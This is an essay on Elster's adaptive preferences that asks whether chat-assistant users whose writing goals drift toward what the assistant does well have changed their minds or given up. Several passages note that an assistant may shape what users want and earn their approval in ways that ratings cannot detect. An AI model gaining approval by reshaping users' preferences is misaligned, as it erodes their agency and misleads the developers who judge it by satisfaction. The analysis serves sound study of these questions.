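# Adaptive preferences in users of chat assistants, and how to tell them from endorsed change

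## A satisfied user whose goals have changed

People often come to want what they can get. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes – Utilitarianism and the Genesis of Wants* (1982), called this adaptive preference formation when it happens without the person choosing it. It may now be happening to many users at once of chat assistants, programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that draft and revise text on request. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than a billion people use the language models behind these assistants, most often for help with writing. Someone who writes with one assistant for months gets used to its style, and may grow happier with it while caring less about their original goals. Some of these people will have adapted in Elster's sense and others will have changed their minds for good reasons, but the two groups can look identical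 from outside.

Ana, an invented user, starts working with an assistant in January because she wants to learn to argue in her own written voice. Every week she rates her satisfaction with the assistant from 1 to 7, and from time to time she ranks her goals. In January her rating is 4.8, and she ranks her own voice first, followed by clear structure, polish and speed. By June her rating has risen to 6.3 and her ranking has reversed, with speed first and her own voice last.

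Ana's goals have drifted. Goal drift here means any change over time in the goals a user states, whatever its cause and whether it was good or bad for the user. The term is deliberately neutral because her figures could fit at least two quite different lives.

### Two histories

In one history, Ana goes through her drafts in March and notices that what she has been calling her own voice is an ideal she took over from a teacher, who admired personal, combative essays. She had never asked herself whether she wanted to write like that, and when she does, she finds that she doesn't. She mostly writes reports for colleagues, and she wants them to be clear and on time. The assistant is good at this, so she rates it more highly.

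In the other history, Ana gives up. She tries a few paragraphs alone in February, and each one looks clumsy beside what the assistant produces in seconds. She tries less often. By April writing alone feels hopeless, and her wish to do it fades. She never decides to drop it. Her weekly irritation at falling short had been holding her ratings down, and it fades along with the wish, so her ratings rise by the same amount and in the same weeks as in the first history.

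Real people may well experience a mixture of the two. Becoming discouraged about an ambition may lead someone to discover that it came partly from other people. The pure cases are still worth distinguishing, because most people would be glad for Ana if she had changed her mind but uneasy if she had given up.

Some evidence suggests that at least the loss of confidence is realistic. *Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) studied 302 people who wrote an argumentative essay with access to a language model. Before each new request to the model, the writers rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that they could finish the task on their own, and how much they trusted the model to support them. Confidence tended to fall over the session while trust tended to rise. Writers whose confidence fell were more likely to ask the model to edit their text directly, while those whose confidence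 dipped and then recovered asked more often for review and feedback. This pattern fits the Ana who gave up. But the median writing time was about 23 minutes, and a dip in confidence over that time is very different from an ambition that fades over six months. Park and colleagues also did not ask whether anyone's goals had changed, so their result makes the beginning of Ana's story plausible but doesn't settle whether the rest is.

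### Being content and getting what one wants

Ana's 6.3 is a measure of felt satisfaction, which is how content a person reports being. Philosophers and economists often mean something else when they speak of satisfying a preference. On the standard view that Heathwood (2016), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, describes, a desire is fulfilled just if the thing desired comes about. The person need not feel anything, or even know. Heathwood repeats a well-known example from Derek Parfit, who imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger is later cured. Parfit's desire is fulfilled although he never hears of it. (Whether this makes his life go any better is a separate matter, and Parfit thought it did not.)

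Ana can have either kind of satisfaction without the other. If she hands in an essay believing that it sounds like her, but every reader takes it for the assistant's work, she is content even though her preference for writing in her own voice is unsatisfied. If her essays have become recognisably hers, but she sees only the rough patches when she compares them with the assistant's smoother drafts, she has what she wanted but still gives the week a 4.

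A less obvious complication is that Ana's preferences can become better satisfied without any improvement in what she gets. Zinke points out in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that a person's preferences and the world can be made to match by changing either one. To illustrate, suppose Ana's top goal is worth 4 points, the next 3, then 2, then 1, and her score is the total for the goals that her essays meet. Suppose also that in both January and June the essays are fast to produce, polished and clearly structured, but do not sound like her.

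| Goal | Does the essay meet it? | Points in January | Points in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| My own voice | No | 4 | 1 |
| Clear structure | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| Polish | Yes | 2 | 3 |
| Speed | Yes | 1 | 4 |
| Total for goals met | | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The essays are the same, but Ana's preference satisfaction has gone from 6 to 9. The weights are arbitrary, though any weights that fall with rank would give a rise. So replacing her weekly rating with a more objective check on whether she gets what she currently wants wouldn't help. In both histories she does get more of what she currently wants, partly because she no longer gives much weight to what she wasn't getting.

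Abdulhai and colleagues provide a partial parallel among real writers. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, randomly assigning 45 to write without a language model and giving the other 55 access to one to use however they liked. They classed 28 of those 55 as light users, who generated less than 40% of their text with the model, and the other 27 as heavy users. They found that significantly more of the heavy users called their writing less creative and not in their own voice. A writer can judge a text this way without being dissatisfied. It is harder to tell whether the loss mattered to these writers. Participants chose how much to use the model, so the heavy users may have cared little about their voice to begin with, and a single essay can't show how anyone's goals change over time.

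### Having a preference and endorsing it

The next distinction is between having a preference and endorsing it. Parfit has an example of this too, which Heathwood also discusses. Someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and that desire will always be satisfied. Parfit expected few people to accept the offer. One natural explanation is that the addict has the desire but does not want to have it.

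Harry Frankfurt supplied the usual vocabulary in 1971. In the definition quoted in lecture notes from Pomona College, a first-order desire is a desire to do something. A second-order desire is a desire about which desires to have or act on. On a busy evening in January, Ana has a first-order desire to paste in the assistant's paragraph and go to bed. She also wants to be the sort of writer who would rather struggle with her own sentence, and she is a little annoyed with herself for reaching for the easy version. This second-order desire conflicts with the first-order one.

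An endorsed preference is one that the person stands behind on reflection. Second-order desires are a good sign of endorsement but not quite the same thing, because they can conflict with one another just as first-order desires do. Ana might want to care about her voice and also want to be rid of a demanding ideal. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon observes that Frankfurt turned to this problem in his later articles, where what matters is which of these desires a person identifies with wholeheartedly.

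Under this distinction, when Ana ranks speed first in June, she may be in any of three positions. She may endorse that priority. She may be describing how she behaves, while regretting that she no longer minds about her voice. Or she may never have considered the matter. Heathwood mentions people who live in the moment and have no attitude toward their own desires, and this must describe nearly everybody some of the time on a question like the style of their work emails. A goal that Ana states is therefore not necessarily one she endorses. If she changed her mind in March by asking herself what she wanted, she has done at least some of the reflecting that endorsement requires, but if she gave up, all three possibilities are open.

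### Why the ratings cannot decide

Evidence helps to choose between two explanations only to the extent that one of them made the evidence more likely than the other did. Write C for "Ana changed her mind", G for "Ana gave up", and R for the whole record of her ratings and rankings. Bayes' rule then gives

P(C | R) / P(G | R) = [P(R | C) / P(R | G)] × [P(C) / P(G)].

The left side is how much more likely C is than G for someone who has seen the record, and the last term is the same ratio for someone who hasn't. The record enters only through the middle term. Both histories lead to exactly these figures, so that term is 1, and an observer who thought the histories equally likely before seeing the record should still think so afterwards. Collecting ratings daily instead of weekly, or on a scale from 1 to 100, would not help as long as both histories lead to the same answers.

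Ana's histories were invented to match. Among real users, the middle term may not be exactly 1. People who have given up might, on average, be slightly less content than people who have changed their minds, or their ratings might climb more slowly. To find out, a researcher would first have to identify the users who had given up by some means other than their ratings. There is also no general reason to expect a large difference. Elster imagined a hedonometer, an instrument that measures how satisfied someone is, and thought it might give the same reading for satisfaction from resignation as for satisfaction from wants that are a person's own. He held that the two still differ in a way that matters. He also thought that we cannot tell from the preferences alone whether adaptation produced them, which applies to Ana's ranking as well as her rating.

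This matters because developers learn from what users express, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of real conversations. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that if we test a system only by whether it satisfies the preferences people express, we cannot tell whether it respects its users' agency or gets their approval by shaping what they want. The assistant may have shaped what Ana wants without anyone intending it, just by writing fluent paragraphs when she asked for them. By the ordinary measures it has served her better each month, but those measures would be the same if she had given up.

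### Whether anything eroded

In the worrying history, Ana's satisfaction rose while a goal she endorsed in January fell to fourth in her ranking by June. Saying that her endorsed preferences "eroded" may assume that the change was for the worse, because the word implies that she lost something of value and gained nothing of equal standing. If she now endorses speed and polish, one endorsed preference has replaced another, and we need a further argument to show that she is worse off.

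People often lose endorsed preferences without harm. Heathwood describes someone who wants for years to go skydiving on his 40th birthday but turns strongly against the idea as the day approaches. Most of us would not make him jump to satisfy his earlier desire. Heathwood also describes someone who cannot get what he really wants, adapts his desires, and now gets everything he wants, which Heathwood says seems unfortunate. Both men have lost an old desire and are content with the new one, so our different reactions must rest on something else, presumably how they lost the old desire.

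Asking Ana in June whether she approves of the change does not avoid the difficulty. Kanwal and Tran include such a test in their formal account, as one of several limits on how an AI system may influence its users. They write τ for the whole course of events and θ_T for the person's preferences at the end of it, and define a quantity D(τ; θ_T) that is high when the person, looking back with those preferences, would have preferred some readily available alternative. A course of events passes if this quantity stays under a set limit. Ana's case passes if she changed her mind, but it may pass just as easily if she gave up, because whatever wore down her wish to write alone may also have worn down her wish to have that wish. Zinke similarly points out that someone who deliberately interferes with a person's preferences could avoid going against any higher-order preference by altering the higher-order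 ones first.

Judging by Ana's January preferences works no better. Kanwal and Tran chose the end point for simplicity and acknowledge that such choices carry moral commitments. If January's preferences replace June's in the formula, both histories look bad, because the goal she cared about most in January ends up ranked last. The January Ana might accept the change if she heard that she would come to see the ambition as a teacher's rather than her own. But she would then be judging how her goals changed, which the record of ratings and rankings does not include.

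This leaves three questions about Ana. What process changed her goals between January and June, and was it the one Elster described? If that process could also have produced her approval in June, what would make the change her own? And what evidence, besides her reported satisfaction and her ranking of her goals, could show which history she had?

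## Elster's account of wants that adapt to what is available

In *Sour grapes*, Elster models adaptive preference formation on the fable of a starving fox who cannot reach some ripe grapes and says that they are sour. The fox stops wanting the grapes because he cannot have them, even though the grapes have not changed.

Economists call the options open to someone their feasible set. In the fable, the fox's wants come to fit his feasible set. Elster thought this posed a problem for utilitarians who judge an arrangement by how much welfare it produces and measure welfare by how well people's wants are satisfied. Suppose someone sharing out the grapes asks who wants them. The fox says he doesn't, so leaving him out doesn't reduce welfare. But he says so because he was already convinced he would be left out, and it is hard to justify leaving him out by citing a preference he has only because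 he expected this. Elster therefore questioned why the satisfaction of wants should decide between options when the limits on those options may have shaped the wants.

Elster republished the essay a year later as a chapter of *Sour Grapes* (Elster, 1983). He wrote there that the two versions differ only slightly, but in the book he is more cautious about how far people can choose their own characters, and he says more about what he means by autonomy, the condition in which a person's wants are their own.

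### A drive that nobody chooses

Elster writes that wanting many things you cannot possibly get is very hard to live with. Wanting fewer relieves the tension, and this change may happen without the person ever deciding on it. Elster compares it to what the psychologist Leon Festinger called the reduction of cognitive dissonance, which means easing the discomfort people feel when their attitudes or beliefs clash. The fox's wish for the grapes clashes with his knowledge that he won't get them. He can't change what he knows, so the wish gives way. Elster says this happens "behind my back", regulated by something like a drive rather than by the person's own plan. If asked why he had lost interest, the fox would talk about the grapes and would not mention his frustration.

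To show that such drives are real, Elster points to people who prefer what they don't have, such as someone who would rather live in London while living in Paris, and in Paris while living in London. He calls such wants counteradaptive, and argues that since nobody could choose to have them, only a perverse drive can explain them. They can do a lot of harm, as in an example Elster takes from the economist von Weizsäcker. A person owns two goods and welcomes any exchange that brings more of whichever is scarcer. He starts with 1/2 of one good and 3/2 of the other. He accepts an exchange that leaves him with 3/4 and 1/2, then another that leaves him with 1/4 and 3/4. He saw both exchanges as improvements, but he now has half as much of each good as he started with.

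Losing a counteradaptive want is therefore good for both a person's autonomy and his welfare, because his wants become more his own and he stops trading himself into poverty. Losing an adaptive want may also make his wants more his own but leave him less content, because he now minds about things he still can't have. Elster thinks this conflict between autonomy and welfare makes adaptation the harder case for ethics.

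Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, doubted that the Paris and London example mirrors the fable. The fox's options have shrunk, but the traveller can leave either city whenever he likes, so his wants depend on where he is, not on what he can get. Elster had seen this difficulty but thought the distinction was only conceptual. Someone in the countryside can choose among many ways of farming, and someone in the city among many kinds of city life, so moving from one to the other also changes a person's options. That seems right for people who cannot easily move, but less so for a traveller who can easily go back.

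### Five processes that are easy to confuse with it

Learning is perhaps the hardest of these to separate from adaptation. In an example Elster borrows from the economist Amartya Sen, a farm labourer could earn more in a factory but would rather stay where he is. Sen remarks that such reluctance often comes from past experience and need not be permanent. If the labourer moves and ends up preferring the city, he may have discovered what city life is like, or he may have got used to it and resigned himself. Elster asks what would happen if he then went back to the farm. Going back would not by itself undo a preference that came from learning, but if he had adapted, his old preference for the countryside would return, because his wants would adjust to the farm as they had to the city.

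Elster says that in cases like the labourer's, the most useful mark of learning is irreversibility, meaning that the change persists after the person moves back. But irreversibility is neither sufficient for learning nor strictly necessary. Some preferences that come from addiction are also irreversible, and people can lose what they have learned without learning anything further, for example by forgetting it. Mongin shows how much this mark leaves open with the example of a farmer who has worked in the city and returns, full of nostalgia, to the countryside. The farmer may be an addict, or he may know something about both lives that his neighbours do not.

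The distinction matters because Elster thinks utilitarians can accommodate learning by giving more weight to what he calls informed preferences, those of people who have experienced both alternatives. These are still the person's own preferences, and no wiser body decides what the labourer ought to like. A government could encourage informed preferences by letting people try out new ways of life without committing themselves. Yet Elster suspects that children who spent every second year in the countryside would have less substance as persons, even though they would choose between town and country with better information.

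Adaptation does not fit this scheme. If the labourer prefers whichever place he lives in, city or farm, his approval after a move is no reason to have moved him, since he would have approved of the opposite move as well. Elster says a policy that relied on such approval could ignore preferences altogether.

In precommitment, people restrict their own options because of wants they already have. Some people marry to stop themselves from leaving each other on a whim. Years later, a husband may still prefer his wife to anyone else, including people he can no longer marry. From outside, he looks just like a man who has come to love the only person available to him, but his preference explains the restriction. Elster mentions others who refuse to marry because they want to be certain that their love is not adaptive. He also warns that precommitment can turn into adaptation. A couple who made it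 hard to leave because they were in love may later stay in love only because it is hard to leave. Mongin adds the example of a soldier who asks for a posting to the front. The soldier restricts his own options, and if he also hopes that combat will make him braver, he is counting on his wants to adapt.

Elster distinguishes adaptation from manipulation, which comes from other people. He quotes the political theorist Steven Lukes, who suggested that the supreme exercise of power may be to give others the desires you want them to have. Contented subjects do suit their rulers, but Elster, following the historian Paul Veyne's work on classical antiquity, doubts that the rulers' interest explains the contentment. He thinks rulers' behaviour may lead their subjects to admire them, but only when the rulers are not deliberately trying to produce that effect. On his account, subjects have low aspirations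 because wanting more would be unbearable to them. In this sense, adaptation arises within the person even when someone else has limited the options. Elster adds that people who invent a justification for their own oppression have not thereby created the oppression itself.

#### Character planning

Stoics, Buddhists and followers of Spinoza have all advised people to fit their desires to what is possible. Elster calls this character planning. It begins with the same frustration as adaptation, but the person notices it, understands its source, and tries to change the desire. He acts on a second-order desire rather than a drive.

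Character planning and adaptation may also differ in their results. Someone who plans his character can in principle match his wants exactly to his possibilities, or keep them slightly out of reach, as Elster thinks happiness requires. Adaptation tends to make people give up more than they need to. This may happen partly because people adapt to the chances they perceive. Where promotion is rare, for instance, they may treat it as impossible and stop wanting it.

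A second difference is that adaptation usually downgrades what is out of reach, while character planning tries to upgrade what is within it. A man in a less than perfect marriage adapts if he dwells on the faults of the women who turned him down, and plans if he learns to appreciate his wife. Suppose he values the marriage he wanted at 10 and the one he has at 4. He can close the gap by downgrading the first to 4, which leaves him with a marriage worth 4 to him, or by upgrading the second to 10, which leaves him with one worth 10. Elster therefore thinks the planner ends up better off. Mongin finds the observation plausible but points out that ordinary utility theory cannot easily express it, because its scales have no absolute zero. On such a scale, lowering the higher value and raising the lower one look the same once the gap has closed.

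Both differences are only tendencies, and Elster says that in general one has to look at how the want was actually formed. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, found three answers in the 1983 book to what one should look for, and argued that none of them works. If adaptation is bad because it is causal, then so is character planning, since conscious decisions have causes too. If it is bad because it is unconscious, then so is becoming hungry or sleepy in the ordinary way. The third answer contrasts drives with second-order desires, but this contrast does not fully match the one between unconscious and conscious change. Colburn imagines someone who is always hungry and deliberately cultivates a taste for cheap food to get as much of it as possible. Her hunger directs the change, but she is fully aware of what she is doing.

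Colburn proposes instead that adaptation depends on the person being unaware of what explains the change, which he calls covert influence. Luc Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, distinguishes adaptation from character planning by whether the person ends up with a coherent set of preferences. Elster did not think that every planned desire was autonomous. Someone might be addicted to will-power, though he considered such cases marginal. In the preface to his book, he also said that his earlier work had been too enthusiastic about people's ability to choose their own character. Some states of mind come about only as by-products of doing something else, and aiming at them directly fails.

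#### Wishful thinking

Elster imagines someone who misses a promotion he badly wanted and could escape his frustration in three ways. He may tell himself that his superiors fear his ability, in which case he misjudges the facts. He may decide that the top job isn't worth having, in which case his values change, and this is an adaptation. Or he may deliberately build a life around the leisure that the lesser job allows him, which is character planning.

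By this standard, the fable illustrates adaptation imperfectly, because if the fox really believes that the grapes are sour, he has made a mistake about grapes. The philosopher Richard Holton makes this point in his preface to the 2016 edition of the book, adding that the fox could have stopped desiring the grapes without making any mistake. Elster concedes that the two processes are sometimes hard to tell apart, and that in the French version of the fable, where the grapes are "too green", the fox is deceived about what he sees. Elster's chapter *Sour grapes* (2016 edition) opens with a remark on the same point by the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, who says that the fox's words would be good Buddhism if he had reached them by exposing the illusion of desire, as he ought to, rather than through an illusion about the grapes.

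In the short run, wishful thinking and adaptation both reduce frustration. In the long run they may have opposite effects, which Elster illustrates with a finding from *The American Soldier*, a study published in 1949. Soldiers were more frustrated about promotion in the branches where they had better chances of it. The sociologist Robert Merton attributed this to excessive hopes, since soldiers who saw many others rise expected to rise too. Elster suggests another possible explanation, that soldiers may have adapted to rare promotion by no longer wanting it. They may have begun to want it again once it became frequent enough and was awarded on sufficiently general criteria.

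Both accounts predict the same frustration, but a utilitarian could treat it differently depending on its cause. He could dismiss frustration that comes from irrational hopes as itself irrational. To dismiss frustration that comes from wanting more, he would have to count some wants for less than others, and the standard theory has no way to do that.

### Freedom to do otherwise

Direct evidence about how a want was formed is usually missing, so Elster looks for indirect signs and finds one through an argument about freedom. Isaiah Berlin had objected to defining freedom as being able to do what one wants, because a tyrant could then make people freer by conditioning them to want less. Elster agrees that satisfying wants produced by conditioning is no measure of freedom, and says the same of wants produced by adaptation. But he thinks that people who have consciously shaped themselves to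 want only what they can get may have a better claim to be free. He defines a free person as one who is free to do everything he autonomously wants to do.

This definition requires a criterion of autonomous wants, and Elster admits that he cannot provide one. He can list many processes that produce non-autonomous wants, but he isn't confident that whatever remains must be autonomous. He can still rule out adaptation when someone knows that they are free both to do what they want and not to do it, because necessity then cannot have shaped the want. For example, a villager who says he wants to stay in his village may have adapted to necessity if the only road out is closed, but not if the road is open and he knows it. Elster acknowledges that some other disreputable process may still have produced the villager's want.

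The inference does not quite seem to hold, even for adaptation. A villager who gave up the idea of leaving while the road was closed might still not want to leave for some time after it opened. Being free now shows that necessity no longer sustains the want, but not how the want began.

Elster adds a second sign that a person's wants have not adapted, which is that he wants to do things he is not free to do. Someone who wants many things he cannot have evidently does not habitually adjust his wants to what is available. In discussing welfare rather than freedom, Elster treats both signs as matters of probability. The larger the set of feasible options, and the further a person's wants go beyond it, the less likely it is that the set has shaped those wants. There is more reason to suspect adaptation when the best available option is also the best the person can imagine, though he may instead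 be lucky or have planned his character well.

### No reversals

Elster tentatively offers a more formal condition to cover such cases. Let S1 and S2 be two feasible sets. Write x P1 y when the person strictly prefers x to y while S1 is the feasible set, and x P2 y when they do so while it is S2. The condition is that there should be no options x and y for which

x P1 y and y P2 x.

The options x and y need not be available in both sets. When the feasible set changes, a strict preference may become indifference, and indifference may become a preference, but a strict preference must not reverse.

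In Elster's example, the fox's preference for raspberries over strawberries should not reverse when he turns away from the grapes. To see what the condition permits, suppose that the fox can at first reach all three fruits and prefers grapes to raspberries and raspberries to strawberries, and that the grapes then go out of reach.

| The fox's ranking without access to grapes | What has changed | Does it meet the condition? |
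|---|---|---|
| Grapes > raspberries > strawberries | Nothing | Yes |
| Grapes = raspberries > strawberries | A preference has become indifference | Yes |
| Raspberries > grapes > strawberries | Grapes and raspberries have swapped | No |
| Grapes > strawberries > raspberries | Raspberries and strawberries have swapped | No |

In the first row the fox hasn't adjusted and is presumably still frustrated. In the second he has adjusted just enough to end his frustration. In the third he has adjusted more than he needed to, since his frustration would have ended once he liked raspberries as much as grapes. The last row is the oddest because losing access to grapes gives him no reason to reverse his ranking of two other fruits. Elster calls such a reversal blatantly irrational.

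In another, darker example from Elster, a free civilian would rather be free than a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once inside the camp, he may come to want most of all to be a guard, with freedom second and life as a prisoner last. If he had instead become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment while still preferring both to being a guard, Elster would have taken this as evidence of truly Stoic self-mastery. This reading is generous, because a prisoner might also become indifferent to freedom through exhaustion and would meet Elster's condition just as well. Meeting the condition therefore does not show that a want is autonomous.

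Breaking the condition does not show that a want is adaptive either. Suppose the fox had always ranked strawberries last without having eaten a ripe one. With the grapes out of reach, he lives on the other two fruits for a week and discovers that he likes strawberries better than raspberries. He now has the ranking in the last row, which breaks the condition, but his ranking changed only because he learned what ripe strawberries taste like. Elster could not object to this change, because he says elsewhere in the essay that when trying something changes your mind about it, the later preference should count.

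One could reply that Elster's condition concerns only preferences induced by the feasible sets themselves, and that the fox changed his mind because he ate strawberries. The fox would then not break the condition, but we would have to know what caused the change before we could apply it, and Elster introduced the condition for cases in which we don't know. A better solution is to combine it with the test of reversibility, by putting the grapes back within reach. A fox who has learned that he likes strawberries will still prefer them to raspberries. A fox whose ranking depends on what he can get will go back to preferring raspberries, and will switch again when the grapes are taken away. If we compare only rankings from after the fox has tried all the fruits, the first fox no longer breaks the condition and the second still does. The earlier caveat about addiction still applies.

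The same doubt applies to one of Elster's own examples. A labourer moves to the city and comes to prefer the more mechanised kinds of farming that he used to rank lowest. Elster counts this as a violation, but someone who has spent a year working with machines in a factory may simply have learned what machines can do.

### Whether the Industrial Revolution made people better off

Elster applies his account to utilitarianism by asking whether the Industrial Revolution in Britain was good for the people who lived through it, a question on which historians disagree. He compares three states. State x is Britain before industrialisation, y is the industrial society that followed, and z is a possible society in which more people share the benefits of industry, or everyone enjoys more of them. People's wants change between x and y. U is how satisfied they would be in each state given their pre-industrial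 wants, and V is how satisfied they would be given their industrial wants. Elster uses no numbers, but the following ones meet all his assumptions.

| | x: before industry | y: industrial society as it was | z: more of its benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| U (pre-industrial wants) | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| V (industrial wants) | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Before industrialisation, people live in x and want nothing else, so their satisfaction is 10. Afterwards they live in y but want z most, and their satisfaction is 6. Although they were happier before, they would hate to go back, because with their new wants x would give them only 3.

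A utilitarian's verdict on the change from x to y depends on what they think can be measured. Ordinal utilitarians use only the order in which people rank the alternatives. That order is x, y, z under U and z, y, x under V, so ordinal utilitarians have no basis for a recommendation. Cardinal utilitarians think that amounts of satisfaction can be compared and added up. They compare people's earlier satisfaction of 10 with their present 6, and conclude that industrialisation should not have happened.

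Elster finds this conclusion unacceptable. He thinks people with pre-industrial wants had adapted to a narrow life, and industrialisation released them. His evidence is that the state they now want most, z, is one they cannot have, so their wants are no longer limited to what is available. They have lost some contentment but gained autonomy, and he argues that the smallest loss of welfare cannot always matter more than the largest gain in autonomy. He says we would not want to solve social problems by handing out huge doses of tranquillisers, and we should not want people to tranquillise themselves by adapting. He quotes Friedrich Engels, who described pre-industrial life as cosily romantic but "not worthy of human beings".

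This argument proves less than its examples might suggest. If y gave people 9.9 instead of 6, a cardinal utilitarian would still have to prefer x, and most readers would probably agree with Elster that so small a loss could be worth accepting. A fall from 10 to 6 is less obviously worth it, and he gives no rate at which autonomy can make up for lost contentment. He denies that frustration is good in itself, since a utilitarian could then simply plan for the right amount of it. He also denies that wanting ever more goods is the best life. Past some point that search becomes a kind of addiction, though he thinks early industrial workers were nowhere near that point.

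Mongin objected that the example breaks one of Elster's own rules. People strictly preferred x to y before industrialisation and y to x afterwards, and Elster's formal condition forbids such a reversal. This is a fair objection to the condition as a test of which wants are autonomous, but it does less harm to the historical argument. If one of the two rankings is adaptive, it may be the earlier one, since anyone released from an adaptation could be expected to reverse some old preferences. The condition can therefore suggest that something went wrong with one of the rankings, but not which one.

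Mongin's other objection is more troubling. The table requires people in pre-industrial Britain to rank an industrial society that none of them had seen, and people in industrial Britain to rank a fairer one that did not exist. He grants that industrial workers might be able to imagine the fairer society, z. But the 8 and 7 in the first row require a farm labourer of 1750 to have foreseen the society to come. A simpler utilitarian comparison uses only the 10 and the 6, so it requires much less information.

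Elster himself also found a gap in the argument. People in state y may have been unhappy because they expected too much, as Merton thought the soldiers did. Elster suggests that people expect no chance of rising in society when hardly anyone does, but that everyone expects to rise once enough people do. Suppose realistic expectations would have raised their satisfaction in y from 6 to 11. A utilitarian who disregards frustration based on irrational beliefs could then favour industrialisation on utilitarian grounds, since 11 is more than 10, and the conflict between welfare and autonomy would disappear. If satisfaction would have risen only to 8, the conflict would remain.

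It is hard to tell which of these is closer to the truth, because wanting something more makes people think it likelier, and thinking it likelier makes them want it more. Elster replies, first, that whether we accept utilitarianism should not depend on such facts and, second, that even people who know their chances are modest may become acutely dissatisfied. He says he is not fully confident in either reply and leaves readers to judge how serious the gap is.

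### Why ethics needs history

Elster objects that utilitarianism takes people's wants as given, or at most asks that people learn about the alternatives first. He considers two other ways to go beyond given wants. The first, following Sen, is to look at people's higher-order preferences. Elster thinks this may help with some problems, but he does not think it is a general solution. The second, following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is to expect public discussion to transform private wants until everyone agrees. Elster worries that people may agree only because a dissenting minority finds disagreement uncomfortable and conforms. Unanimity is then suspect for the same reason as perfectly contented wants, and one has to ask how it came about.

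Elster concludes that "ethics needs history". Preferences alone may not reveal adaptation, so information about the present may not be enough to guide a present choice. He finds a precedent in Aristotle, who held that before we blame someone, we may need to know whether they were free to choose at some earlier time as well as now.

A record of someone's past preferences could partly substitute for the full history. If a person's wants vary systematically with the options available to them, that person probably tends to adapt. But Elster expects the correlation to be crude, because people who adapt in one period or one part of their lives may not do so in another.

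Even a complete history of a want would be of limited use without some idea of what makes it the person's own, which Elster's 1983 book does not supply. In a passage that Colburn quotes, Elster says that autonomy will have to be "a mere residual", whatever is left after removing the wants that certain irrational processes have shaped. Colburn replies that this is circular. It identifies autonomy by excluding wants like the fox's, but we need to know what autonomy is to explain why those wants should be excluded.

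## Whether a chat user's change is adaptation in Elster's sense

The fox cannot reach the grapes, but Ana can close the chat window, change assistants, or write the report herself. By Elster's test of freedom to do otherwise, necessity cannot have shaped a person's want if they are free to act on it, free not to, and know both. Ana knows that nobody makes her use the assistant, so her preference for its drafts seems not to be adaptive, though it may be flawed in other ways.

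Some users exercise this freedom. In the essay study by Abdulhai and colleagues, 12 of the 55 writers with access to a language model refused to let it generate any of their text.

Elster's other sign of unadapted wants is wanting things one cannot have, since people who do so are probably not in the habit of adapting. Ana showed this sign in January, when she wanted a voice that her essays lacked. In June, the three goals she ranked highest were the three that the assistant met, which suggests that she had adapted. But Elster considered this sign weaker than freedom to do otherwise, so the objection should still hold, provided that Ana is free and knows it.

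### What Ana is free to do

The result of the test depends on which want we apply it to. Ana is clearly free to hand in the assistant's draft or not, but the want that faded was her wish to argue well in her own written voice. Nobody stops her from trying, though she may be unable to succeed, at least by Friday. Her result therefore depends on how formal freedom relates to real ability, which Elster mentions as one of several problems he cannot discuss in his essay. She passes the test if freedom to write in her own voice only means that nothing prevents her from typing, but she may not if it means that she can do it well enough to hand in the result.

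The answer also depends on how much time she has. In February she could not write a good combative essay in an evening, but with weekly practice she might have managed it by the summer. This complication doesn't arise in the fable, because the fox will never reach the grapes.

Finally, the test requires Ana to know that she is free. Someone who could write well alone but is convinced that she can't fails this requirement, and her wants may adapt to that belief, just as Elster thought people might stop wanting a promotion they wrongly believed impossible. The best reply to the objection is therefore that Ana may now believe she has fewer options, even though she can still close the window.

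### Skills, memory and friends

Losing a skill shrinks the set of options a person really has. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some people an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems, removed it without warning, and compared them with people who had worked without it throughout. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, people who had lost the assistant solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for the others.

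Participants could also skip problems, and they were not penalized for wrong answers, so skipping meant choosing not to try. The two groups did not differ reliably in how often they skipped. But people who said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers skipped 13% of the final problems, against 5% of those who had asked it for hints or clarifications. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so asking for answers may not have caused the skipping. Still, the pattern resembles Ana's behavior in February, when she tried less and less often.

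That experiment took about 15 minutes and involved arithmetic. The evidence over longer periods is less well controlled. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises two studies. Strömberg and colleagues (2026) used 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students, and estimated that adopting AI raised their homework scores but lowered their closed-book exam scores. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The doctors found adenomas, a type of growth, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The colonoscopy study comes closest to showing a skill weakening through disuse, because the doctors already had the skill, but other things may have changed over the same period.

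An experiment on writing had the opposite result. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) taught 2,238 people five principles of professional writing. Some then practised on a cover letter with an AI tool, some practised without it, and some did not practise. Everyone then rewrote a new letter unaided. Those who practised with the tool wrote the best letters, and their advantage was just as large a day later. In a further experiment, people who only read a letter revised by the tool improved as much as people who practised with it, so users seem to learn from the tool's examples.

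This is encouraging if Ana wants to write clearly. But the raters scored the letters on the five principles, including brevity and ease of reading, and not on whether they sounded like their writers. Over six months with an assistant, Ana might get better at writing in its style and lose some of her ability to write in her own.

People may also misjudge what they can do. In the cover letter experiment, those who had practised with the tool rated their skill about as highly as the other participants rated theirs, although they had improved more. The essay writers in Park and colleagues' study tended to lose confidence as they worked with a model. A user could therefore think she has fewer options than she does. She could also overestimate her options. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found that people who had asked for help with logic puzzles did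 worse once the help was gone, and that predictions based on their assisted performance were too high.

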